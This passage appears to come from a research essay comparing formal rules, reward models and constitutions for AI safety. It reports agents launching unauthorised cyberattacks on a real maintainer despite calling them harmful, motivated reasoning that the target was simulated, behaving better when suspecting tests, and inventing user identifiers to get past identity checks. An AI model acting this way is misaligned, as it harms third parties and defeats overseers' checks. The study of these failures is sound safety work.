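An agent on a long task periodically replaces its record of the work with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, or that the internet connection was real. They either let the model continue, with simulated tools, or asked it about the situation. When asked, the model said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope once the summary had about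 four additions. When allowed to continue, it still attacked in every run, even with all 16.

They then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack, and it attacked in three of 25 runs. The direct prohibition changed its behaviour far more than the facts that made the attack wrong, although a general principle against harming people should have applied to those facts. Three violations in 25 runs are still far too many for a rule against attacking strangers.

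Five of the six other models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they called the attack harmful when asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. The size of the gap between a model's judgments and its actions depends on the question it is asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

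Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they couldn't test this without details of the training. They also found signs of what they call "motivated reasoning". When they asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave arguments that didn't support its conclusion. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such files. Every clearly invalid argument they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

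This resembles a grounding error. "Do not harm real people" was the right principle, but the model misjudged whether it applied. In RoboGuard, the model that connects rules to the surroundings doesn't receive the user's request, so the task can't influence its judgement. A model that follows a constitution has to use the same network to judge the facts and complete the task. Also, depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

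To find out how common the behaviour is, the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an unauthorised attack in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 0% to 8%. Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, which may partly explain the improvement. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because it stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its tool calls were made up. All these experiments used cybersecurity challenges, and the gap may be smaller in other kinds of work.

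### OpenAI's five values

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them:

- *Faithfulness to human intent* is the foundation and means understanding and helping with what matters to people.
- *Harm minimization* means respecting firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of actions.
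- *Honesty and transparency* cover what the model knows, what it does and what it is unsure of.
- *Human agency* means helping people to understand their situation, make their own decisions and carry them out.
- *Care* means considering the situation of everyone the work touches, keeping to social and professional norms, and producing work that others can depend on.

OpenAI says it made the change because its models are becoming more capable, so they take more consequential actions and more often face situations their instructions don't address. For example, a delivery robot might be told to wait behind a ramp until the ramp is clear. If construction has made that spot the only way past, waiting there would block everyone. A model that understands the purpose of the instruction could wait somewhere else or ask its operator.

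Such freedom can go too far. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because the model would be replacing the person's judgement with its own. The model should instead point out consequences the person may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. It must also support human oversight, including correction and shutdown.

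The Spec still has rules alongside the values. OpenAI sets firm limits, and within these the Spec determines whether developers' or users' instructions take priority when they conflict. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that most other rules are defaults that developers and users can change. Mowshowitz sees the new version as similar to the old one in practice, and as still focusing more on rules of action than Anthropic's constitution, which emphasises character.

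One of the new rules addresses the problem in the AISI incident. Unless someone explicitly tells the model otherwise, it should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. The model then doesn't have to judge whether the people affected are real, which Mythos 5 got wrong. A rule can therefore make a principle easier to apply by replacing a difficult question of fact with a default. But the model still has to follow the rule, and three of the 25 runs with an explicit prohibition ended in an attack.

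Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance for difficult cases, where the values often conflict. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to Constantin, and is trying new ways of training them on its values.

### Proofs and test scores

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a "formal framework for model behavior". It is not formal in the way an LTL formula is, because no program can determine by fixed rules whether a conversation shows "care". OpenAI uses another language model to measure compliance. This grader receives the Spec, the conversation and a rubric for the relevant principle, and gives a score from 1 to 7. A program converts the median of five such scores into a pass or a fail. When the grader and human reviewers disagree, people check whether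 the rubric, the grader or the reviewers were wrong.

The result is an estimate based on a sample. Suppose a model passes all of 1,000 test conversations, and the grader makes no mistakes. The usual 95% interval still includes failure rates of up to about 0.37%, which would allow up to about 3,700 failures a day across a million daily conversations. The estimate is also reliable only if the test conversations are typical of real ones. It is weak evidence of how the model will behave in a new country, with a new set of tools or on a much longer task. The estimated failure rate can also be too low if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them.

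If the propositions are correct and every relevant action passes through the monitor, no run violates an enforced formula, regardless of how the model represents its situation or what justification it generates for the action. In a new environment, engineers have to check the grounding and, for a shield, the model of the dynamics. Once these are right, the guarantee applies again without a new sample of the model's behaviour, whereas developers who rely on principles have to test the behaviour again.

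For the AISI test, a suitable formula might be G ¬*outside*, where *outside* is true whenever the model tries to connect to a computer that is not on an approved list. This formula would have blocked the attack whether or not the model thought the maintainer was simulated. UK AISI likewise argues that test environments have to prevent harm even when models misbehave. But the formula would also have cut off the internet access that AISI deliberately allowed. A narrower formula could let the model read public web pages but stop it from changing them. It would be harder to ground, because somebody would have to determine which of the many possible requests to a website change something.

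## What each approach leaves uncovered

The formula G ¬*outside* keeps an agent away from strangers' computers, but an agent could obey it and still delete its employer's files. When rules fail to prevent harm, the remedy depends on why they failed. The table lists four reasons for failure, with examples for the hospital delivery robot.

| Why the rules failed | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
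| Nobody wrote the requirement. | The robot carries an infection from one ward to another. | Someone has to think of the hazard. |
| The language can't express the requirement. | "A nurse can always switch the robot off." | A different logic |
| Blocking actions can't enforce it. | "The robot comes when a nurse calls it." | A deadline or a plan |
| The robot misreads a term. | Its camera takes a glass door for an open doorway. | Better grounding |

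RoboGuard's remaining failures, for instance, came from missing or wrong formulas, so a better checking program would not have prevented them.

### What the 1999 survey counted

The case for a short catalogue of patterns rests largely on a survey by Dwyer and colleagues. They collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and student projects from Dwyer's graduate course, and found that 511 (92%) matched a pattern.

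| Pattern | Specifications |
|---|---|
| Response | 245 |
| Universality | 119 |
| Absence | 85 |
| Precedence | 26 |
| Existence | 26 |
| Response chain | 8 |
| Bounded existence | 1 |
| Precedence chain | 1 |
| No match | 44 |

Response, universality and absence make up about 80% of the total, and about 80% of the specifications apply to the whole run.

The criteria for a match were generous. About ten specifications were plainly wrong, because the formula contradicted its English description or made no sense. Dwyer and colleagues counted these as matches if they could tell what the writer meant and that meaning fitted a pattern. They also counted 49 specifications that fitted no pattern except two variants of response, which they discovered during the survey and added to the catalogue. Without those 49, the match rate would be 83%.

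That is a sensible way to improve a catalogue, but it doesn't show that the patterns cover 92% of what people need, because most entries were requirements that somebody had already written as a formula. A requirement that an engineer had given up on formalizing, or had never thought of, was very unlikely to have reached the survey. The Specification Patterns website also asks contributors for requirements that existing tools might verify, which it says typically restrict whether or in what order events occur. The catalogue also sorts its patterns into occurrence and order.

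The authors, their collaborators and their students wrote 304 of the 555 specifications. They also wrote more of the unmatched specifications than everyone else did, so their involvement didn't simply inflate the result. But they wrote 139 of the 304 after the catalogue existed, and all of those matched. The catalogue may have helped them express what they wanted, or they may have stopped writing requirements that it couldn't express.

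### Coverage in industry

Requirements that engineers wrote in ordinary language for their own use are a harder test. In *Applying Restricted English Grammar on Automotive Requirements*, Post, Menzel and Podelski tried to restate 245 requirements from five Bosch car projects with Konrad and Cheng's catalogue, which includes the original patterns and timed ones. They could not restate 39. After they added three patterns of their own, 14 remained, which were unclear, lacked context or described how something should look.

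In *Reassessing the Pattern-Based Approach for Formalizing Requirements in the Automotive Domain*, Filipovikj, Nyberg and Rodriguez-Navas did the same with 100 requirements from the truck maker Scania, without first filtering out those that don't describe behaviour. Patterns fitted 70 of them. Another 24 defined data, such as where a fuel reading comes from, and the last six could not be formalized. Patterns therefore again fitted 92% of the requirements about behaviour.

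For some of the 70 requirements, the matching pattern may not capture what the engineer meant. One requires the system to use the value "not set" if the parking-brake signal reads "error" or "not available". Filipovikj and colleagues could express this as a response, in which the replacement eventually happens, or as a universality pattern with an "after" scope, in which the value stays "not set" for the rest of the run. The engineer presumably wanted the replacement at once and only while the signal was faulty. The researchers still count the requirement as expressible because at least one pattern captures the meaning as they understood it.

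A term can also go wrong before any sensor is involved, as in another Scania requirement. The low-fuel warning must come on at 10% for tanks of up to 900 litres and at 7% for larger ones. According to the document, two settings, one each for the left and right tanks, determine the tank size, but it doesn't specify how. When the researchers asked, the engineer said this had seemed too trivial to write down. Presumably the two sizes are added together, so on a truck with two 500-litre tanks, a programmer who read only the left-hand setting would apply the 10% threshold instead of the 7% one.

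In banking software, however, the original eight patterns covered few of the requirements. Bianculli, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012), in *Specification patterns from research to industry*, compared requirements from research papers about software services with those for 100 randomly chosen services at the bank Credit Suisse. The eight patterns accounted for about 63% of the matched requirements in the papers, but about 2% at the bank. Most of the bank's requirements concerned averages and maximums, such as the average number of client requests per hour, which the original catalogue does not cover. The papers were also less varied than they appeared, because their 104 case studies contained only 36 distinct examples. One of these, a loan approval, appeared 13 times.

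| Requirements | Number | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 1999 | 555 | 92% |
| Bosch cars | 245 | 84%, or 94% with three added patterns (including definitions of data) |
| Scania trucks | 100 | 70%, or 92% of those about behaviour |
| Research papers on software services | 290 | 94% with an extended catalogue |
| Credit Suisse services | 625 | 90% with an extended catalogue, at most 2% with the original eight patterns |

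The extended catalogue in the last two rows includes patterns that Bianculli and colleagues added while classifying the requirements, so its rates are high partly because they fitted the catalogue to the data. Similarly, Menghi and colleagues drew their robot patterns from the robotics literature, so a good match with that literature would be weak evidence that the patterns cover a particular hospital's requirements. Backes, Whalen and colleagues (2016), in *On Implementing Real-time Specification Patterns Using Observers*, found timed patterns sufficient for the real-time requirements of one real avionics system.

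Engineers can apparently extend a catalogue to cover most of the behaviour described in their documents, although a catalogue from another field may cover almost none of it. Coverage rates don't account for hazards missing from the documents.

### Requirements about what could happen

Of the 39 requirements that Post and colleagues could not restate at first, 25 required something to be *possible*. For example, it must be possible to start the engine when the gear is in park. Such requirements were most common in early-stage projects, before engineers had worked out exactly when the engine should start.

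LTL can't express this because an LTL formula is true or false of a single run. Suppose a hospital requires that a nurse can always switch the robot off. An engineer might write that whenever someone presses the button, the robot is off at the next step:

G (*pressed* → X *off*).

If nobody presses the button all day, the run satisfies the formula even if the button is disconnected. But the requirement is about what would have happened if a nurse had pressed it, which the day's record can't show.

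Other logics can express possibility by describing all the ways a run might continue from each state. The three patterns that Post and colleagues added rely on such a logic. But a program can check these formulas only against a model of the robot, because a record of actual behaviour doesn't include runs that didn't happen. If the model assumes that the button works, the check will pass even if the wiring is faulty.

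### Rules that blocking cannot enforce

Response, the most common pattern in the 1999 survey, is usually a liveness property. Response and existence together make up nearly half the survey. Their share varies between fields. At Scania, only 13 of the 70 matched requirements used either pattern, and precedence was the most common.

Suppose a nurse calls the robot, which is six steps away, and the rule is

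G (*called* → F *arrived*).

At each step the robot can wait or move. Waiting one more step never violates the rule, because the robot could still set off afterwards. A shield that removes only actions that would make compliance impossible therefore never removes "wait", and the robot may wait forever. The shield can keep the response possible, for example by stopping the robot from entering a room whose door will lock behind it, but it can't ensure that the robot responds.

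With a deadline of ten steps, the rule becomes a safety property. The robot can wait for four steps and still arrive on time. After that, the shield compels the response by blocking every action except moving towards the nurse.

The deadline also has to be achievable in the model. If visitors in the model can stand in the corridor indefinitely, the imaginary opponent can always make the robot late. The program then removes every state in which a nurse might call, which may be all of them. The engineer can instead assume that visitors delay the robot by at most three steps per trip. The trip then takes up to nine steps, and the robot can wait for only one. If visitors delay it by more than three steps on a trip, the guarantee no longer applies.

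When no sensible deadline exists, an agent can commit to the response in a plan, as Soteria requires for follow-up actions such as reading a file back after writing it. This works for software whose tools reliably return a result. A hospital robot can plan the trip to the nurse, but the plan can't ensure that the lift arrives.

### When nobody wrote a rule

Suppose the robot delivers lunch to an isolation ward and then to a ward for transplant patients. Its wheels pick up bacteria in the first ward and leave them in the second. Nobody at the hospital or the manufacturer has considered this hazard.

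The robot has kept its drawer shut, stayed out of the operating theatre and got permission before entering each room, as its formulas require, so the shield permits the trip. A formula allows whatever it doesn't forbid. Engineers can instead list what is allowed and forbid the rest, as G ¬*outside* does for computers. A list of approved rooms would keep the robot out of a new laboratory that nobody had assessed, but it wouldn't prevent this harm, because both wards are on the list and the harm comes from visiting one after the other. Anyone who reads the formulas can at least see that none of them mentions infection.

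A reward model scores every trip, including trips unlike anything in its training clips. It probably scores this one highly, because the robot was quick and kept out of people's way, but it might score it low for an irrelevant reason, such as the colour of the floor in the isolation ward. Either way, the score looks the same as one based on thousands of relevant comparisons. Raters could not easily have prevented the mistake, because a two-second clip of the robot in the transplant ward doesn't show where it was ten minutes earlier.

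A constitution might contain the principle "do not harm patients", which clearly applies. A language model has also read a lot about hospital infections, so it might see the problem and ask for its wheels to be disinfected. This is the only one of the three approaches that could respond sensibly before anyone noticed the hazard. But the model has to think of infection while delivering lunch, and Claude Mythos 5 showed that a model can recognise a harm when asked about it and still cause it during a task. The model could also overreact and refuse to enter more than one ward a day. The principle doesn't specify how clean the wheels have to be or how long lunch can wait.

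Once somebody notices the problem, the formula is the easiest of the three to correct reliably. Let *isolation* be true when the robot is in the isolation ward, *other* when it is in any other ward, and *cleaned* when someone has just disinfected it. The absence pattern with the scope "after *isolation* until *cleaned*" gives

G ((*isolation* ∧ ¬*cleaned*) → (¬*other* W *cleaned*)).

From then on, the shield blocks the trip every time, as long as *cleaned* really means disinfected. For the reward model, the hospital would need clips long enough to show both wards, and raters who knew which ward was which. The constitution needs only one more sentence, but the developers would then have to test whether the robot follows it.

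### When principles conflict

Principles broad enough to apply to unforeseen cases will sometimes conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such conflicts on a large scale. They took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 that Claude models express in ordinary use, and had language models write requests that bring the two values into conflict. In one request, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats.

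Twelve models answered more than 300,000 requests. For each request, one of the twelve, Claude 4 Opus, wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), which the researchers used to score every model's answer. Over 70,000 of the requests produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

Disagreement between companies' models may only mean that the companies want different things, so the researchers also checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec OpenAI had published at the time. Three models from different companies judged the answers, and the table counts an answer as flagged if most of the judges found that it broke the Spec or that its compliance was unclear.

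| Requests | At least one of the five answers flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Strong disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is more informative. If five models give very different answers, at least one should be acceptable, unless the Spec rules out every answer. Zhang and colleagues found requests where it seemed to do so. When information could be dangerous but also has legitimate research uses, providing it may break the safety rules, while refusing breaks the instruction to assume good intentions.

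A failure shared by all the models isn't always the Spec's fault. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Spec required them to present any point of view on request and included a similar example about a tobacco company. Zhang and colleagues see a conflict between that requirement and the Spec's principles on factual accuracy, but the models might have disobeyed a fairly clear instruction. The percentages come from requests designed to cause conflict, so they don't measure how often ordinary users run into one. OpenAI has since rewritten the Spec, and there is no comparable test of the new version.

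Ambiguity was a separate problem. Any two of the judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. Their overall agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a user asked how a bank assesses loan applications, and the model gave a simplified example. One judge considered it harmless teaching material, while another considered it financial advice without the required disclaimer. The Spec was also too coarse to separate good answers from poor ones. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, the judges passed both the models that only refused and those that also suggested safer ways to stay protected.

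*Mind the Gap* (2026) explains that annotators and training algorithms have to use discretion in these cases, deciding between conflicting or vague principles when they rank a model's answers during training. The published text doesn't record what they decided.

Formulas can conflict too, but a program can find the conflict in advance. Suppose one rule forbids the robot from ever blocking a corridor, and another requires it to stay beside a patient who has fallen until a nurse arrives. If a patient falls in a narrow corridor, no action satisfies both. A program that computes the shield will remove that state and every state from which a fall could lead to it. The engineer will see that the winning region now excludes most of the hospital, and she will have to decide which rule takes priority. With a constitution, the AI model makes that decision after the patient has fallen. However, the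 program will find the conflict in advance only if the engineer's model of the hospital includes falls.

### Deception and the value of partial rules

Some harms are hard to specify because people disagree about what counts as an instance. G ¬*deceives* is a valid absence pattern, but nobody has a test for *deceives* that works in every conversation. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a parent asks for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplies one. One judge found nothing false in it, while another thought that deliberately leaving out two well-established theories violated the Spec's requirement of factual accuracy. An engineer training a detector for *deceives* would first have to settle this disagreement to label the training data.

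A reward model doesn't need a definition of deception, but it learns from raters who may be deceived. If they believe a false answer, they may well prefer it to an honest one that admits uncertainty. A constitution can use the word "deceive" in its ordinary sense, but people disagree about whether that sense covers borderline cases.

Supporters of formal rules can reply that a rule is worthwhile even if it covers only part of a harm. A precedence rule could require that an agent report a task as done only after the relevant tool has confirmed it, with a task number linking the report to the confirmation. A monitor would block every false report of this kind, whatever the agent's reasons. The rule wouldn't cover misleading omissions, but unattended software agents could do a lot of damage with false reports alone.

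Evidence on how much partial rules help is mixed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 works on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. In one, a monitor that predicts violations reduced unsafe behaviour by household agents by 65%. In another, up to 94% of unsafe actions were blocked in customer-service tasks, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents tried to get around the blocks, for example by inventing user identifiers to get past an identity check. Dantas and colleagues caution that this result comes from a single study.

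How a system handles a blocked call may explain part of the difference. Agent-C, which has the model replace a forbidden call with a permitted one, raised the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed from 66.1% to 70.6%. An agent that only receives a refusal has to work out what to try next, and it may choose an unsafe action that no rule covers.

Little of the research in the review concerns the rules themselves, either. Only eight of the 38 works deal mainly with specification, compared with 15 on verification and ten on enforcement (one work counts under two headings). Even eight may be too high. Three of the review's authors rescreened some of the records and all voted to exclude three of the specification works, because those works translate English into logic in general and don't involve agents.

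Translating requirements into a formal language is difficult. On a benchmark for translating descriptions of planning problems, 96.1% of GPT-4o's outputs were well formed but only 24.8% had the right meaning, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Current models may do much better. But five of the eight works are about translating requirements already stated in English, and even a perfect translation would not include a requirement nobody had stated, such as one covering the bacteria on the hospital robot's wheels.

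## The human work each approach requires

Before the hospital robot can obey the rule about disinfected wheels, somebody has to write the formula, connect *cleaned* to the washing station, and check that the robot really stays out of the other wards until then. The formula also applies in a second hospital, but people there have to connect it to a different washing station and check the robot again. For n hospitals, the total work is

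F + n(m + c).

F is the work people do once, such as writing the formulas, training the first reward model or drafting a constitution. The term m is the work of adapting the result to one new environment, for example by grounding propositions, measuring how slippery the floors are or collecting new comparisons. The term c is the work of checking the robot in that environment and fixing any problems.

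Suppose a manufacturer is choosing between a shield and a model trained on a constitution. All the hours in this table are assumed.

| | F | m | c | 10 hospitals | 40 hospitals | 100 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas and a shield | 400 | 30 | 20 | 900 | 2,400 | 5,400 |
| Constitution | 1,000 | 5 | 30 | 1,350 | 2,400 | 4,500 |

With these numbers, the shield takes less work for fewer than 40 hospitals and the constitution takes less for more than 40. But if testing the second robot took 50 hours per hospital instead of 30, the shield would take less work for any number of hospitals. As n grows, F matters less and the comparison depends more on m and c.

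A robot maker that licenses a language model doesn't have to draft the model's constitution or train the model, but it would probably have to write its own formulas.

### Writing formulas by hand

Dwyer and colleagues believed that their patterns would help people write specifications faster and more correctly, but they had not tested this. Czepa, Amiri and colleagues tested it twenty years later with 215 computer science students in Vienna (*Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*, 2019). They randomly assigned each student to LTL, patterns, or Event Processing Language (EPL), a query language for monitoring streams of events.

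The students had a week to study an introduction and then up to 90 minutes for five tasks about bank loans, hospital treatment and building work. The rule in one task required a certified renovator to be present during all cleaning from the time lead contamination was found until the renovation ended. Three experts graded each answer for how much of the rule's meaning it captured.

| Participants | | LTL | Patterns | EPL |
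|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's students | score for meaning | 28.5% | 50.2% | 38.2% |
| | average time | 43 min | 49 min | 45 min |
| Master's students | score for meaning | 30.9% | 46.9% | 49.7% |
| | average time | 52 min | 56 min | 59 min |
| Students from either group with a year or more in industry | score for meaning | 30.5% | 48.6% | 44.5% |
| | average time | 49 min | 49 min | 49 min |

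The results support half of the 1999 belief. Patterns made the answers considerably more correct, but none of the differences in time was statistically significant. Even with patterns, the average answer captured only about half of the intended meaning. EPL did about as well as patterns among the more experienced students, so patterns are not the only way to improve on raw LTL. Professional engineers with proper tools might do better than students working on paper. Grading the answers took the three experts about half a year alongside their other duties, which suggests that checking formulas by hand is laborious.

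Patterns were also easier to understand than EPL, and EPL easier than LTL, in two experiments with 216 participants in total (Czepa and Zdun, 2020, *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*).

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied which mistakes people make with LTL and why. They began the project after a speaker at a robot planning talk explained LTL incorrectly and nobody in the audience objected. They tested students who had taken a course that covered LTL and researchers who had used or studied it.

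| Participants | Wrong when translating English into LTL | Wrong when translating LTL into English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

Writing was harder than reading for every group. The most common writing mistake was leaving out a G. Without the G, "whenever the robot carries medicine, its drawer is shut" becomes *medicine* → *shut*, which applies only to the first step. A robot that set off empty, collected medicine and then opened its drawer in the corridor would satisfy this formula. Patterns should prevent many such mistakes because the template already contains the G.

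When reading, half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven in 2022 interpreted "until" in its weak sense, so they would presumably misread the "past avoidance" pattern for robots.

Some students also added a G where it didn't belong, as in (G *red*) U ¬*red* for a light that stays red until it changes. If the light starts out red, this formula requires it to stay red forever and also to stop being red. Even specialists can miss a case in such formulas. Greenman and colleagues call this one unsatisfiable, but strictly speaking a run in which the light isn't red at the first step satisfies it.

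### Checking whether a formula is good enough

An engineer who approves a formula for a shield has to consider every run that the formula allows. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to do this for a simulated game of capture the flag. The formulas were in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with time limits and numerical measurements. Each participant saw 30 cases, each with a starting position and a formula that restricted the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the formula would win and, if not, whether no plan could obey it or some plan that obeyed it would lose.

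The participants answered 45% of the cases correctly on average. Half of the cases were valid, so somebody who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. The participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid formulas and usually wrong about formulas that allowed blue to lose. Accepting an invalid formula is the worse mistake for a safety rule, because the shield will then permit the harmful behaviour.

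The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Participants preferred formulas written in English to symbols or decision trees, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. So translating a formula back into English for a reviewer, as ContrAgent does, may make the review more pleasant without making it more reliable.

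In this game a computer could have found the losing plans, because the rules define winning exactly. A hospital has no such definition, so the reviewer has to compare the formula with what the staff want. Siu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers example runs next to the formula, or having them choose among several formulas instead of approving one, but they had not yet tested either idea. PROPEL's questions work somewhat like the second idea.

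### Automatic translation

If people are bad at writing formulas, language models could write them instead. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system in which several generators each translate the same English sentence into LTL for finite runs. A program turns the candidates into automata, finds runs that some accept and others reject, and uses the differences to guide revisions until the candidates converge. On the stricter versions of two benchmarks, 96.4% and 100% of the final formulas were correct. These figures are much higher than the 24.8% that GPT-4o achieved on a different benchmark for planning problems.

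However, the researchers first removed 48.43% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. The scores therefore apply to sentences with a reasonably clear meaning, and people still have to decide what the others mean. When the researchers applied the system to driving law, the main obstacle was missing vocabulary. No translator can correctly formalize "give way to emergency vehicles" if none of the available propositions refer to emergency vehicles.

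Amazon Web Services sells a service called ARc that checks chatbots' answers against a company's policy. An, Bayless and colleagues describe it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A language model first turns the policy into logical rules, which mostly concern facts, such as whether a passenger is entitled to a refund, rather than the order of events. Three translations of the chatbot's answer into logic must then agree, and a solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules.

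The first version of the paper, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), reported "soundness" above 99% and described the false positive rate as near zero. Soundness here means the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a program that approved nothing would score 100%. The newer version gives the full counts for policies that no person had reviewed. It also gives the counts for three language models that judged each answer directly against the policy and had to agree.

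| | ARc | Language models as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 169 of 1,131 | 366 of 1,131 |
| Incorrect answers approved | 10 of 558 | 30 of 558 |
| Soundness | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| Share of approvals that were wrong | 5.6% | 7.6% |

About one in 18 of ARc's approvals was wrong, only slightly better than the judges did without formulas. ARc also approved only 15% of the correct answers. An and colleagues consider this acceptable because the service gives reasons for each rejection, so the chatbot can revise its answer or pass the customer to a person. People still have to do some of the work these rejections create.

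Human review improved ARc's results in a case study of Ryanair's refund policy. After reviewers spent "several person-hours" correcting the rules, ARc approved 20 of 44 correct answers instead of 11, and its wrong approvals fell from two to none. The test was small, and only about a third of its 62 cases were held back from the reviewers, so the gain on new questions could be smaller.

Much of the reviewers' work was interpretation. The policy offers a refund for delays of at least five hours but doesn't specify whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it. It also doesn't specify what happens if somebody dies on the day of travel rather than before it. In another case, the language model had turned "no refund if the flight operated and you didn't travel" into a rule without exceptions, although a later passage exempts passengers who were denied boarding. ARc flagged the contradiction,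 and a person had to correct the rules.

Longer documents require more of this work. ARc produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from 274 pages of another policy. If a reviewer spent an assumed three minutes on each rule, reading them all once would take about 73 hours. A reviewer who read them one at a time could also miss contradictions like the one about denied boarding. Soteria's sets are much smaller, at 24 to 41 formulas per domain, and took a few hours to prepare.

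### Comparisons for reward models

The human work a reward model requires varies enormously. McKinney and colleagues used 2,000 comparisons for their simulated runner. A program made the comparisons, but a person taking five seconds on each would have finished in under three hours.

Comparing a language model's answers takes far longer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons, each judged by three to five people. The average comparison contains about 6,000 characters (roughly 1,000 words) of conversation and answers, and raters had to write a sentence or two to justify each choice. At an assumed five minutes per judgement, three judgements per comparison would take about 10,000 hours in total, not counting comparisons the researchers discarded.

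More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, so the average rater contributed only about 20 to 30 judgements to the final data. Recruiting and training the raters must have been a large share of the work. Two companies, Scale AI and Translated, supplied the raters.

| Part of the dataset | Comparisons | What raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | no specialist qualification |
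| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | a degree in the subject |
| Programming | 8,857 | work experience as a software engineer |
| Languages other than English | 8,063 | fluency in the language |

These numbers give a rough idea of m for a new field. Under the same assumptions, the science and mathematics part took people with degrees about 1,200 hours. But Wang and colleagues didn't test how small each part could have been, so a reward model might need less data than they collected. They collected much less for individual languages, with about 170 comparisons for Indonesian and about 90 for the programming language Bash.

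The number of comparisons people must make also depends on how the new environment differs from the old one. If a robot moves to a hospital with green floors, correcting its preference for red floors might take only a few dozen clips, if somebody suspects the problem. A robot that starts handling medicines might need thousands, from raters who know about medicines. The HelpSteer3 data would not help much with harmful requests, because the researchers filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and answers.

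Wang and colleagues removed outliers before calculating how well the raters agreed. The resulting agreement is 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with large disagreements counting for more than small ones. For each comparison, they kept only the three scores closest to one another, and dropped the comparison if even these were far apart. If five raters gave scores of 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3, where positive scores favour answer B, the final data would contain only 2, 2 and 1. The raters would seem to nearly agree that B is better, although two of the five preferred A.

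Raters' habits can also differ between suppliers. Scale AI's raters mostly gave clear preferences, while Translated's more often judged the two answers to be about equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, though Translated's prompts may also have been easier. A developer who changes supplier when moving to a new country could therefore unintentionally change what the reward model learns.

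Disagreement among raters limits what more hours of their work can achieve. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on an older Anthropic dataset of human choices. All ten scored below 0.74 on a ranking measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Oprea and Bâra attribute this partly to raters valuing different things, such as detail or strict refusals. Giving the models each answer's length, toxicity and relevance, and whether it was a refusal, raised the best score to 0.84. Since length is one of the shortcuts that PRISM tries to remove, some of this gain may come from predicting raters' habits rather than recognising better answers.

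AI labelling replaces the human raters. GPT-4 judged the answers in the UltraFeedback and Nectar datasets, for example. People still have to choose the prompts, write the judging instructions and check a sample of the results, so most of the time saved is in work that grows with the number of comparisons. Wang and colleagues object that the labels can be only as good as the model that produces them. GPT-4 is known to favour its own answers. It chose the better answer in 86% of cases on one benchmark, but that figure may be too high because the benchmark used GPT-4 to decide some of the correct answers. Current models are much stronger, but a developer entering a new field still needs some human judgements to find out how reliable they are there.

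### From a constitution to a trained model

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 has more than 20,000 words and takes about an hour and a half to read. Its main author was the philosopher Amanda Askell. Most of the remaining work is producing and checking the training data, which is many times longer than the constitution.

Claude wrote 350 million tokens for the largest collection of documents that Kutasov and colleagues tried. If a token is three quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, one person would need about 17,500 hours to read them all. People can therefore check only samples, and a mistake in the instructions for generating the text may affect thousands of documents before anyone notices. The researchers' dataset of advice to users had only 3 million tokens, which a person could read in about 150 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work.

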